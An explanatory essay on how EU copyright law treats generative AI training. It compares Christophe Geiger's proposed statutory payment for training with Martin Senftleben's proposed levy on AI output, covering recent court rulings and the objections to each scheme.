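# Christophe Geiger's training remuneration and Martin Senftleben's output levy on generative AI

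## How EU copyright law treats AI training, and why both scholars want a statutory payment

Companies train generative AI models on very large collections of human work, such as books, news articles, photographs and recordings. Copyright covers much of this material, but EU law gives its creators no general right to payment when a company trains on it. Two European copyright scholars, Christophe Geiger of Luiss Guido Carli University in Rome and Martin Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam, want legislators to create such a right. Under their schemes, AI companies would have to pay but would not need to ask each creator for permission.

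Geiger (2025), in *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes*, would let companies train on protected works but require them to pay the authors for that use. Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, would instead make providers of generative AI pay for the literary and artistic content their systems generate. Both scholars spoke at a conference in Munich in November 2025, days after a court there ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics.

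Copyright lawyers call the use of works to train a model "input" and the text, images, sound or video the model generates "output". So far EU legislators have written copyright rules for input but, as Senftleben observes, not for output.

### The exceptions for text and data mining

Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, the EU's 2001 copyright directive, gives authors and certain other rightholders the reproduction right, which is the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copying, whether temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. Developers normally download and store copies of works to assemble a training set, so without an exception they would need permission from every rightholder whose work is in it.

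The Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive, 2019) contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which it defines broadly as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to obtain information, such as patterns or correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. Article 4 covers anyone, including commercial companies, so most AI developers depend on it. Developers must have lawful access to the works and may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires. They must also leave out any work whose rightholder has expressly reserved it under Article 4(3) (the "opt-out"), which for online material means something like a machine-readable notice.

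It was at first unclear whether "mining" includes training a model that writes songs. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, largely treats such training as mining. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for detecting and respecting opt-outs. Recital 105, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers need the rightholder's authorisation to mine a work after an opt-out. So a company may train free of charge on any work it can lawfully access until the rightholder objects, and after that it must stop training on the work or buy a licence. The law sets no payment either before or after the objection.

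Some scholars reject this reading. Geiger names Tim Dornis, Sebastian Stober and Eleonora Rosati among those who hold that training involves copies that the exception does not cover. He thinks that legislators never designed the TDM exceptions for generative AI.

### The courts up to December 2026

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics and won in the Munich Regional Court on 11 November 2025. According to Geiger, the court held that memorising lyrics through training involves reproductions that the TDM exception does not cover, and that a system communicates lyrics to the public when it displays them in response to a prompt.

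That reasoning concerns memorised works. Much of what a model retains is instead what Senftleben calls general embeddings, numerical parameters that abstractly represent what the training software extracted from human works. He thinks a court could hardly treat these as infringing copies, and cites *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided a week before the Munich ruling. Geiger reads the English judgment as finding no infringement in training, because the pictures were not reproduced. Senftleben takes narrower points from it, about abstract parameters and about whether the disputed training happened in the UK. His reading is safer, since a court that doubts whether training took place on its territory has little reason to rule on training as such. The judgment does not bind courts in the EU.

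A second GEMA case, against the music generator Suno, appears to have gone further. The music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that on 31 July 2026 the Munich court barred Suno from reproducing certain songs or training on them without consent, and ordered it to disclose related profits. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno admitted using the latter during development. Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages, but laut.de reported that this point was not finally settled. Neither Munich ruling was final that summer, because the Suno judgment was new and the appeal in the OpenAI case was still pending.

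A Hungarian dispute has brought the question before the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation binds courts in every member state. Like Company, which runs news portals, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's example, a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

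Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion in this case, C-250/25 *Like Company v Google*, on 3 November 2026. He urged the judges not to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the articles, and that the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which training is not. He nevertheless gave his view that training involves reproduction and that the TDM exception generally permits it. He does not think that the three-step test, which limits how far copyright exceptions may go, calls for a different reading.

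According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he attached two limits. Developers may not collect data from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or break technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. He was stricter on output. A chatbot that fetches a news article to answer a question may infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original.

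In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar cautioned that he would sometimes express "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December 2026. If they adopt his view of training, training will remain free of charge by default throughout the EU, and creators who want to be paid for it will need either an effective opt-out or a new law.

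### Objections to the opt-out and to licensing

Geiger and Senftleben both doubt that the opt-out will bring creators that money. Geiger starts with the text of Article 4, which he finds unclear about when something online is lawfully available, how to declare an opt-out, and whether that decision belongs to the author or to the company that has acquired the rights.

The technical part of this problem may be shrinking. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists what automated visitors should leave alone, and Cornelißen notes that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against training. But there was still no agreed standard in October 2026, according to *Key Issues* (2026), a set of points for a European Commission consultation on copyright from Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences. Creative Commons also complained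 that existing tools are not respected and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. A robots.txt file also does little for a photographer whose picture is on somebody else's website.

If the opt-out does work, the developer must do without the material or negotiate, and negotiation is expensive. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright*, a 2023 digest of an article by Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia, explains why it is hard even to list the protected works in a training set. The threshold for protection is low, nobody has to register a work, ownership is split among several people and countries, and the data about who owns what are poor. A developer who wanted to license everything would face the same obstacles before negotiating a price.

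Senftleben expects developers to respond by dealing with large publishers and producers, who can license a large and varied catalogue in one contract and deliver the digital files as soon as it is signed. Individual authors and small rightholders with niche repertoires may never get an offer, which he describes as a "winner takes all" risk. Geiger sees the same concentration among buyers, where only the very big technology companies benefit and start-ups do not. He also fears that Europe will become unattractive to AI developers if many rightholders refuse permission. Both are predicting how the market will behave, and Senftleben presents his prediction as a plausible danger, not a measured effect.

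The two scholars also worry that creators may see little of the money from a licence. The rightholder who signs it is often a publisher or producer, and the creator's share depends on their earlier contract with that company. A creator who took a single fee for everything under a buy-out contract has hardly any basis for claiming a share of the AI money. Even a contract with continuing royalties may not help. Senftleben imagines a publisher that calls its deal with the AI company a "data supply agreement" and then disputes that the income counts as licence revenue.

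Authors have statutory claims to fair remuneration that override bad contracts, but they seldom use them because they fear being blacklisted as "difficult" and never working with a producer again. Senftleben cites research from 2018 and 2020 for this, which predates AI licensing. Applying its findings to AI licensing is an extrapolation, but it seems reasonable because the creators depend on the same producers.

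### The case for licensing

Defenders of licensing can reply that the market is developing as legislators hoped. Senftleben describes a clear trend towards individual deals, citing Rosati on the growing number of licences, and Geiger mentions OpenAI's agreements with the Financial Times, News Corp and Shutterstock. Senftleben concedes that creators under contract with a large catalogue owner may earn more from such deals than from a flat collective tariff. Consent also matters to authors who object to AI training on moral grounds and do not want to be paid for it.

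The Munich rulings add some pressure on developers to license works. If a model that has memorised works infringes copyright, developers need licences to sell it safely, even where an exception covers the training, so rightholders with a credible lawsuit can bargain.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, favoured requiring consent. According to Senftleben, Voss's 2025 draft report for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee treated applying the TDM exceptions to generative AI as a mistake. Without them, developers would have to obtain consent before adding a catalogue to a training set. The draft report states a political position and does not change the law. Senftleben warns that the idea could backfire if legislators adopted it, because Articles 3 and 4 are the only provisions in which they have confirmed that using works merely as data affects the reproduction right.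 Without the exceptions, a developer could argue that it never needed permission. Szpunar's view that training involves reproduction makes this less likely, though he formed it with the exceptions in force.

Others would keep the opt-out and repair it. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, defends it as a compromise that spares developers from negotiating over every item and leaves rightholders in control. He too says its success depends on standardised, machine-readable reservations. He adds that any rule on training data trades gains for the AI sector against gains for rightholders, and that copyright still protects creators at the output stage.

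The growing number of licences shows that AI companies will pay somebody, but it is little evidence of whether a translator or a session musician receives any of the money. The case for licensing does not answer that part of the scholars' diagnosis.

### Levies and collecting societies

Europe already has a way of paying creators for uses that nobody can license one by one. Under a private copying levy, the law allows people to copy works for their own use. In return, the makers or importers of copying equipment and storage media pay a charge on each item, which they usually pass on in the price. A collecting body then divides the money among creators and rightholders, typically using surveys and sales figures, since nobody knows who copied what. Geiger says legislators chose this arrangement because they could not control private copying and wanted to protect people's privacy. He cites a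 study that put worldwide collections at EUR 1,046 million in 2018.

The collecting body is a collective management organisation (CMO), such as GEMA. It acts for many creators and publishers, charges users according to a tariff and distributes the proceeds under its own rules. CMOs can also sell ordinary licences, including AI licences, but Senftleben doubts that they can compete with publishers there, because a CMO administers the rights but may not have the files of the works.

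Mandatory collective management removes that competition because only the collective management organisation (CMO) can exercise the claim. An AI company cannot bypass it by dealing with authors directly, and no author has to confront a producer alone. If the law also forbids creators to waive or transfer the claim, a buy-out contract cannot take it from them.

Belgium has created a right of this kind for streaming, which is now before the Court of Justice in C-663/24 *Streamz*. Authors and performers who have assigned their exclusive rights to a producer keep a claim to payment directly from streaming services and content-sharing platforms. They can neither waive nor transfer this claim, and CMOs exercise it for them. Subsidiaries of Google, Spotify and Meta contest the law, as do the record companies Sony, Universal and Warner.

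In Advocate General Szpunar's view, EU law does not in principle forbid a state to separate the right to authorise a use from the right to receive payment for it, although some of the detailed Belgian rules he examined conflict with the freedom to provide services (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, press release, 19 November 2026). Rightholders must also remain able to allow the use free of charge. The case is about streaming, but a legislator writing a similar payment claim against AI companies would probably have to let creators offer their work for free.

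## Geiger's proposal: payment for the use of works in training

The Belgian streaming law adds a claim to payment but leaves the exclusive rights intact, so rightholders can still refuse a licence. Geiger would go further for AI training, replacing the power to refuse with a claim to payment for creators. Copyright lawyers call this a limitation-based remuneration right, because the claim comes with a limitation of the exclusive right. They also call such uses "permitted but paid".

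Geiger (2024) sets out the scheme most fully in *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI*, though he offers it only as preliminary thoughts.

### How the scheme would work

Geiger would first abolish the opt-out in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive. Commercial developers could then train on protected works without permission, and existing reservations would lose their effect. Sacem, the French CMO for music, announced in October 2023 that it would opt out for all 200,000 of its members. Under Geiger's scheme, developers could train on those members' songs despite the opt-out, but would have to pay the songwriters.

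A French bill of September 2023 would instead have required rightholders' consent to training, attributed authorship of the output to the training works' creators, and obliged companies to list every creator's name. Geiger calls this impracticable because the list could include millions of names.

In Geiger's scheme, the payment depends on the training alone. A developer owes it even if the finished system never produces anything like a particular author's work. If the system's output does copy protected parts of a work, the rightholder can still sue for infringement, as Geiger pointed out in Munich.

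A collective management organisation (CMO) would collect the money. Geiger suggests making collective management mandatory, mainly because it would get the system running quickly, but he does not insist on it. The 2025 Wolters Kluwer post *Limitation-Based Remuneration Rights* adds that such claims can be inalienable. Its fallback, in case big rightholders block a statutory right, is extended collective licensing, in which a CMO negotiates a licence that also covers creators who are not members, unless they opt out. That would be easier to pass into law, but it would bring back the opt-out that Geiger wants to remove.

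The money would go to human creators only. According to Infojustice's summary of a talk in June 2025, Geiger mentioned that some existing schemes split the proceeds equally between authors and producers. EU law allows both models. In its 2015 *Reprobel* judgment, the Court of Justice objected to a rule that gave publishers part of the compensation for copying without making them pass any of it on to authors. Legislators responded with Article 16 of the CDSM Directive, which lets member states give publishers a share. Geiger, Scalzini and Bossi stress in *Time to (Finally) Reinstall the Author in EU Copyright Law* (2025) that Article 16 does not require this. They would pay authors and performers, and leave any protection of publishers' investments to separate, narrower rights.

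Geiger would give research better terms by broadening Article 3, the exception for scientific research. He borrows James Love's comparison that it is more serious for a database to lack an important scientific paper because of a licensing dispute than for the owner of a pop recording to withdraw it. Legislators would have to draw the line between research and commerce carefully, because a model that a university trains for research may later be used in a product.

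### The human rights argument

Geiger bases the scheme on human rights, which bind the legislators who write copyright law. If his argument holds, providing for payment is a duty legislators owe creators, not just a sensible policy. He relies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR).

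| Protected interest | Main provisions | What Geiger derives |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in culture and sharing in science | Universal Declaration, Art. 27(1); ICESCR, Art. 15(1)(a) and (b); EU Charter, Art. 13 | A right to train generative AI |
| Freedom of expression, including artistic expression | Universal Declaration, Art. 19; EU Charter, Art. 11 | Further support for the right to train |
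| Creators' material interests | Universal Declaration, Art. 27(2); ICESCR, Art. 15(1)(c); EU Charter, Art. 17(2); ECHR, Protocol 1, Art. 1 | Payment for commercial use |
| Creators' moral interests | Universal Declaration, Art. 27(2); ICESCR, Art. 15(1)(c); ECHR, Art. 8 | A limited right to object |

Geiger bases the right to train AI systems on what people can do with them. Refik Anadol, for example, trained one on the digital archives of the Museum of Modern Art in New York, and the museum acquired the resulting artwork, *Unsupervised*. Generative systems need large numbers of works, including protected ones, so he concludes that the rights to culture, science and expression support training. These rights belong to human beings, so the AI industry's interests count only to the extent that they help people create, and a company's wish to recover its investment has no human rights protection.

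Creators also have rights in the works that developers use. Article 27(2) of the Universal Declaration protects the "moral and material interests" that result from a person's scientific, literary or artistic production. Geiger infers from this article and from the protection of property that creators have an "overarching and unwritten right" to payment for the commercial exploitation of their works, unless a competing human right justifies free use.

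A right to train is compatible with a right to payment only if creators do not also need the right to refuse. According to Infojustice, Geiger argues that Article 27 does not require legislators to protect authors through exclusive rights. He finds support in the German Constitutional Court's schoolbook decision of 7 July 1971. The court accepted that the public's interest in access to cultural works could justify taking away an author's right to refuse, but held that the author did not therefore have to supply the work "free of charge".

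So the law should permit training and make commercial developers pay for it.

### Does protecting creators require payment for training?

This step is weaker than the rest of the argument because Article 27(2) does not specify which uses of a work must earn money. Geiger needs that openness to drop the exclusive right, but it also allows a state to protect creators in other ways, such as stronger contract law, public grants or a levy on output.

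Geiger also accepts that some uses should stay free, and Geiger and colleagues name quotation and parody. A commercial newspaper may quote from a novel without paying, so the commercial purpose of AI training cannot by itself explain why developers should pay. Competition is a better reason because it gives creators a much more specific grievance. Senftleben (2026), in *The AI Act/Copyright Interface*, explains that generative systems can imitate human works only because they have analysed them, and that their output may then destroy demand for the work of the same creators. But this damage occurs when the output reaches the market, so it supports a payment on output at least as well as one on training.

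The schoolbook decision also gives Geiger's proposal only limited support. It concerns authors who have lost the right to refuse the use of their works, whereas Article 4 still lets authors refuse by opting out, even if the opt-out works badly. The decision therefore gives legislators a good reason to introduce payment if they abolish the opt-out, but it does not show that they must do either. It also interprets the property clause of the German constitution, which does not bind the EU.

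Since 2018, Japan has allowed developers to use protected works for machine learning without permission or payment, even commercially, provided that the aim is not to "enjoy" the ideas or emotions expressed in them. Japanese lawyers disagree about how far this covers generative AI, and one country's practice does not settle what human rights require. But the Japanese law makes it harder to present payment as the only possible balance.

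Excluding publishers raises a further problem, because a publisher that has bought the rights to a book owns property too. Under Geiger's scheme, it would lose the power to license training and get no share of the payment. Article 17(2) of the EU Charter reads only "Intellectual property shall be protected" and doesn't mention authors, though Geiger interprets it in light of the international provisions, which do. Geiger and colleagues reply that property has a social function and that investment has a weaker claim to protection than creative work. That reply justifies limiting the publisher's right more easily than it justifies paying the publisher nothing, so I would not count on every court accepting it.

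The human rights argument makes a good case that legislators are allowed to replace the opt-out with a payment, and would have trouble abolishing the opt-out without one. It does not establish that they have to require payment for training while creators can still opt out.

### The limited right to object

Some creators do not want AI companies to use their work, even for payment. Geiger would let them object only under their moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection with a work, for instance against distortion.

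Geiger proposes a sliding scale in which an author's objection becomes stronger as the human rights case for training a system becomes weaker. Training a system to produce racist or discriminatory works has little or no claim to protection, so an author could oppose the use of their work for it. In Munich he added harm to the integrity of information, which would cover some disinformation.

This objection would be difficult to apply before training. Companies build general-purpose models for many uses, and an author can rarely know in advance that somebody will use one for racist propaganda. Geiger compares the situation to an ordinary violation of moral rights, especially where the original work is recognisable. In practice, the objection would probably work mostly against offensive output. A novelist who simply dislikes AI would be paid but could not refuse the use of their work in training.

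### Remuneration, not compensation for harm

Private copying is Geiger's main precedent, but EU law gives private copying levies a different purpose. *Private Copying Global Study 2026*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, explains that the compensation must relate to the harm rightholders suffer when the law restricts their exclusive right.

Geiger and colleagues want payment for AI training to reward people for creating works, whether or not anyone can show that they lost money. This matters because the harm from adding one more photograph to a training set may be close to zero, or at least impossible to prove. The purpose of the payment also affects who gets paid, because a publisher that owns a restricted right can ask for a share of compensation for the restriction but has no obvious claim to a reward for creation.

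Geiger's position was less clear in 2024, when he suggested adjusting the amount to the economics of the AI sector and to the creator's potential losses. A legislator could consider losses when setting a rate without making them a condition of payment, but would need to say so. Otherwise, AI companies could use the case law on private copying to argue that they owe nothing unless harm is proven.

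### What the private copying figures tell us

Geiger cites worldwide collections of EUR 1,046 million for 2018. Nearly all of that came from Europe. CISAC's *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026) gives a figure of EUR 1.06 billion for 2024, an increase of little more than one per cent in six years, before inflation. The comparison is rough, because the 2026 edition covers the copying of text and images on paper for the first time. But CISAC also finds that revenue in 2023–2024 was similar in real terms to revenue in 2007–2010.

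These figures support Geiger's claim that CMOs can collect large sums for uses they cannot observe. They also suggest that levy revenue does not grow automatically. In Japan, private copying revenue has fallen sharply because the list of devices subject to the levy has not kept up with technology. Revenue from a fixed charge on AI training could also fall if legislators tied the charge to a technical measure that soon became outdated.

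The settlement announced in September 2025 in the American lawsuit *Bartz v Anthropic*, over books from a piracy site, was worth 1.5 billion dollars. That is more than private copying levies raise worldwide each year, although the settlement was a single payment for past conduct.

### What Geiger leaves open

Geiger proposes no rate. He wants independent monitoring to keep the payment from becoming an obstacle for start-ups. Geiger and colleagues would have the amount set by law or negotiation, possibly with a specialised EU authority as mediator.

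How to measure use is equally unsettled. Private copying levies are charged on phones and hard drives, but training has no equally obvious object to charge. A tariff could be based on the number of works, the amount of data or the developer's revenue. In their digest for Wolters Kluwer, Geiger and Iaia say that developers should share their revenues with authors, which suggests a tariff based on revenue, but they give no formula.

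In a Romanian radio case in July 2025, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not require a minimum flat payment for record producers, and that a tariff may depend on a broadcaster's revenue alone if the national court finds the result equitable. Under such a tariff, an AI company that gives its model away, or earns little in its first years, would pay almost nothing however many works it had used.

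The CMO would then have to divide the money. The AI Act obliges providers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary need not list individual works, so a CMO would probably have to estimate which ones they used. Geiger suspects that training on very successful works makes a system's output more valuable, as with a song in the style of a famous singer, but says that researchers would have to test this. If he is right, paying according to that value would favour stars. Geiger and Iaia worry about this and suggest redistributing money to niche creators. Their concern is reasonable, since in one survey that Geiger and colleagues cite, the top tenth of writers earned about 47 per cent of all writers' income in 2022. But redistribution is a different aim from paying for commercial value, and Geiger does not say how much weight each should have.

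Geiger has not settled on a supervisor either. In Munich he raised the possibility of using the European Commission's AI Office or a new European copyright agency. The AI Office already deals with developers' training summaries. An independent copyright agency would be better placed to judge tariffs and distribution, but it does not exist yet.

### How the idea developed

The proposal predates the current debate about generative AI. In 2017 and 2018, Geiger suggested a statutory payment for creative reuse, where an artist builds on someone else's protected work, as in music sampling. The artist would not need permission, but the original creator would share in the income from commercial uses.

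In 2018 Geiger, Giancarlo Frosio and Oleksandr Bulayenko applied the same approach to commercial TDM. They were thinking of businesses that search large collections of material for paying customers, and they wanted to avoid penalising European start-ups that develop AI. At the time, the payment was mainly meant to make access easier.

In *The Forgotten Creator*, first circulated in 2023, Geiger and Iaia (2024) applied the idea to generative AI and based it on human rights. They found precedents besides private copying. Under Article 99 of the Italian copyright law, for instance, an engineer whose project solves a technical problem in an original way can claim payment when others carry it out for profit, but cannot stop them. This right to payment lasts 20 years.

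In 2025, Geiger and colleagues included AI training in a broader argument that contract law alone has not secured fair pay for creators and that legislators should make wider use of statutory payment claims.

### Frosio's and Lucchi's proposals

In their digest for Wolters Kluwer, Geiger and Iaia list Frosio's proposal for generative AI as similar to their own, and distinguish both from Senftleben's output levy. Because Frosio and Geiger made a joint proposal in 2018, Frosio's later proposal is better understood as a continuation of their shared work than as independent support for Geiger.

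Nicola Lucchi of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona reached a related conclusion in *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The study calls a statutory remuneration scheme "essential". CMOs would administer it using usage data that outsiders can audit. Developers would keep standardised logs of their training data, and the AI Office would check random samples. Lucchi gives more attention than Geiger to how a CMO would find out what developers had used. Non-profit and open-source projects below certain limits on computing power or revenue would have lighter duties.

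His study is less definite about what should trigger payment. He considers both a collective licence and a levy on AI output, so his is only partly a proposal about training. He also favours exploring a return to prior authorisation, with a public register of permissions, whereas Geiger wants to remove the need for permission.

A web article, *European Parliament Demands Unwaivable Right to Fair Pay for Creators*, instead says the study proposes a new exception for AI training, combined with a right to payment that creators could not waive. This would closely resemble Geiger's scheme. But it is hard to reconcile with prior authorisation, since a developer who needs permission for every work cannot also rely on an exception. Lucchi's summary suggests first strengthening authors' existing rights and later adding statutory mechanisms, but does not explain how much of the permission requirement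 would remain once those mechanisms were added.

The article's title is also misleading, because the study gives Lucchi's views and not the Parliament's. The Parliament took its own position on 10 March 2026, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*, it called for fair remuneration but also for rightholders to be able to keep their works out of training. Its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), refers to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, as Geiger does, but the members who voted for it wanted rightholders to keep the power to refuse, which Geiger would abolish.

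## Senftleben's proposal: a levy on what generative AI produces

Geiger would charge AI companies for the works they train on, whereas Senftleben would charge them later, when they offer a finished system to the public and it produces texts, pictures or music. He sketched the idea in 2022 and developed it in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (June 2023). The charge has changed little since then, but he has revised who would receive the money and whether creators could still keep their works out of training.

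### From the prompt to the payment

Suppose a company offers an image generator in Germany and a user asks it for a watercolour of a harbour. Under Senftleben's scheme, the company owes a levy on the picture, wherever it trained the model and whether or not the picture resembles an existing painting. A collective management organisation collects the money and divides it among creators. If the picture copies protected parts of somebody's painting, the painter can still sue even if the company has paid the levy.

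The levy would cover only literary and artistic output, which Senftleben identifies with copyright law's test of originality. In the EU, a text or picture is original if it reflects its author's free and creative choices. The law recognises such choices only in humans, so pure AI output has no copyright. For the levy, the output is treated as if a human had made it, and it counts if copyright would then protect it. The watercolour would pass this test, but a list of train times would not. This treatment applies only to the levy, so anyone may still use the watercolour freely.

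It is less clear whether the test applies to each output or to the system as a whole. In *Win-Win* (2025), Senftleben considers it enough that a system can generally produce content that could replace human works. His March 2026 article instead ties the duty to pay to output that meets the standard. The difference matters for a chatbot that writes poems for some users and rewords invoices for others. If its general ability is enough, the provider may have to pay for the invoices too. If only qualifying output counts, somebody has to sort an enormous number of answers, and sorting might not exclude much because the threshold for originality is low. EU law also protects computer programs as literary works, so legislators would have to decide whether AI-written code counts and whether programmers should share the money.

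Senftleben's payment rule comes from broadcasting. Under Article 8(2) of the EU's Rental and Lending Directive, a radio station that plays a commercially released record owes a "single equitable remuneration", which the performers and the record producer share. The provision entitles them to payment but does not let them stop the broadcast. Senftleben's draft replaces the radio station with the AI provider, and the record with output that could substitute for a human work. The precedent shows how a right to payment can work without a right to refuse, but it does not explain why an AI provider should owe anything. A radio station plays somebody's recording, whereas an AI picture may contain nothing that belongs to anyone.

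### What providers would pay, and how a CMO would divide it

Senftleben suggests charging providers a percentage of what they earn from subscriptions and advertising, a percentage of their annual turnover, or an amount based on the number of outputs or prompts. He wants the levy to make AI content more expensive as well as to raise money. He names no rate, but says the levy could in theory be high enough to cancel AI's cost advantage over human work.

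He also says that companies could no longer give generative AI away unless they paid the levy themselves. A charge per prompt would cover free services without advertising, which a charge on revenue would miss. It would also best fit the promise in his Munich talk, *Das outputbasierte KI-Grundeinkommen* (2025), that every prompt generates income for creators, regardless of how much training is going on. But it would be hard to apply to models that people download and run on their own computers, because the provider never sees those prompts.

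Only a collective management organisation (CMO) could claim the money. In 2023 Senftleben preferred a single CMO for all of Europe. In his 2026 version, one CMO would receive the payments and, where necessary, pass them on to the CMOs for music, text and other fields.

The American copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson doubts that collective licensing can work for AI. According to Senftleben, she argues that training data contain billions of works with a vast number of owners, so administration would use up much of the income and leave each owner very little. She also fears that similar schemes in many countries would together make AI too expensive to develop, especially for smaller companies.

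Senftleben replies that a CMO would not have to calculate what each work contributed. It could divide the money among categories and genres and pay it out together with its members' other royalties. Prompts could guide the division, so that illustrators would receive a larger share if users often asked for illustrations. This answers much of the objection about administration, but individual payments could still be very small, depending on the rate and the number of people sharing the money. Providers would pay only once they had begun to sell a product, though a levy on turnover would also fall on a young company with sales but no profit.

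### Why payment is due for output that infringes nothing

Copyright protects an author's expression, but not ideas, concepts or styles. Output that borrows only a style therefore does not infringe copyright, and the levy is mainly meant to cover such output. Senftleben admits that finding a legal basis for the payment is the harder part of his proposal.

One basis Senftleben suggests for the levy is the *domaine public payant*, the "paying public domain". When the copyright in a novel expires, publishers can print it without paying anyone. The German copyright scholar Adolf Dietz objected that publishers made good money from dead authors while living ones struggled. In 1990 he proposed a new right owner, "the community of living and creating authors", which would receive part of the income from such works through collective management organizations (CMOs). The German government had already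 included the idea in its proposal for the 1965 copyright act, but the legislature left it out.

Senftleben applies Dietz's idea to styles and concepts, which belong to nobody, like works whose copyright has expired. AI developers have extracted them from the whole body of human work. Living authors and performers look after and continue to develop that body of work, so he thinks they may ask for a share of the proceeds. He considers the argument stronger for AI than for works out of copyright, because today's authors contributed nothing to Goethe's *Faust*, whereas an AI system needs human works to learn to imitate human art. He says this holds even for a system trained on machine-made material, because human works were used earlier in the chain.

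The analogy shows that legislators could fit such a claim into copyright law, but it is less convincing as a reason to do so, because human authors use the same free material. A crime writer who has learned from Raymond Chandler's style owes nothing for it, so the use of free material cannot by itself explain why an AI provider should pay. The explanation must be that AI systems use this material on a huge scale and may take work away from the people who created it. Those are serious reasons, but they would support a levy without any theory of the public domain. The German history gives the proposal little support, since the legislature rejected the payment. Some people who otherwise sympathise with creators may also resist the idea. Geiger, who reviewed the 2023 article for the legal journal Jotwell, expected that supporters of a strong public domain might not want one that costs money.

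Senftleben's other main argument concerns the parameters that a model derives from human works, which the system activates whenever somebody enters a prompt. He suggests that legislators give authors and performers a right to payment from the provider each time its system uses these parameters to generate literary or artistic content. They could not use this right to forbid anything.

Senftleben makes an earlier version of this argument in *Win-Win*, where he describes the levy as a delayed payment for training and compares it to private copying levies. In *Padawan* (2010), the Court of Justice allowed member states to charge the suppliers of copying equipment, although people do the copying later, at home. With AI, the copying happens before the charge, but in both cases the use that justifies the payment is separate from the event that triggers it.

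The activation right goes further because it treats every prompt as a new use. Creators would receive money for as long as a system was in use, even if its developer never trained another model. The right also handles the example of the crime writer better, because the developer did copy protected works to obtain the parameters.

Its weakness is that it would give authors a claim over knowledge derived from their works, which copyright has so far left free. Legislators can create new rights, but they would have to justify this one, again by the scale of the use and the harm to creators. Activation also does not determine which outputs should be subject to the levy, because a model uses its parameters to give train times as well as to write poems. That selection would have to be based on the originality test.

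The choice of legal basis would matter for a model trained only on books whose copyright has expired. Under an activation right, no living author would have an obvious claim, since none of their works helped form the model's parameters, whereas the community of authors could still ask for payment under the *domaine public payant*.

Senftleben's third basis for the levy is the three-step test, because a payment for output could keep the harm that AI systems do to authors' legitimate interests within reasonable limits.

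### From cultural funds to a basic payment

In 2023, Senftleben proposed using the levy mainly to finance social and cultural funds. These could support authors who lose work to AI, help them learn new skills, and pay for new artistic projects. A fund also avoids the need to determine whose work influenced which output.

EU law leaves room for paying levy income into social and cultural funds. Austrian law required a collective management organisation to give half of its private copying income to social and cultural institutions rather than directly to the people entitled to it. As Senftleben explains, the Court of Justice accepted this in *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), provided that the institutions actually benefited those people and did not discriminate against foreigners. Because the case concerned only half of the income, it does not clearly establish that a whole levy could go into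 such funds.

In *Generatieve AI* (2023), a Dutch article on the same proposal, Senftleben keeps the opt-out but suggests that individual rightholders should receive levy income only if they do not opt out. This would give them a reason not to use the opt-out.

*Win-Win* goes much further, proposing that legislators let developers train on all available works, with no opt-outs, licences or lists of training material, and that providers pay the levy in return. Senftleben expects this to produce culturally richer models. If European works are hard to use, he argues, developers will rely on foreign or mainstream material, and smaller cultural traditions will become less visible in AI output.

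The two sides of this exchange, which Senftleben calls a "win-win", would not take the same risk. Developers would gain free access immediately, while creators would give up their power to refuse in return for a levy whose rate nobody has set. Authors who reject AI on moral grounds would lose their veto. In 2026, Senftleben acknowledged this and suggested that the law could require providers to filter their output, much as EU law already expects large platforms to block infringing uploads. A novelist's work would still be in the training set, even though a filter could stop the system from reproducing recognisable parts of it.

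His March 2026 article therefore presents several options. A legislator who wants to raise as much money as possible for creators could require both licences for training and a levy on output. Another legislator could choose the exchange described in *Win-Win*. The third option is a compromise: the levy funds a basic payment for every creator and rightholder who belongs to a CMO. Members can give up this payment to sign a better individual licence. They can also give it up to withdraw their works from training if they object to AI, but then they receive nothing.

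This restores the creator's power to refuse but brings back a problem that *Win-Win* would have removed. In that article, Senftleben asks whether a developer can take works out of a finished model, and whether a company may keep offering a model it trained before an opt-out. The same questions arise when a novelist withdraws from the basic payment. A CMO's list of withdrawals would be easier to consult than notices scattered over many websites, but the developer would still have to find every copy of the withdrawn works in its data.

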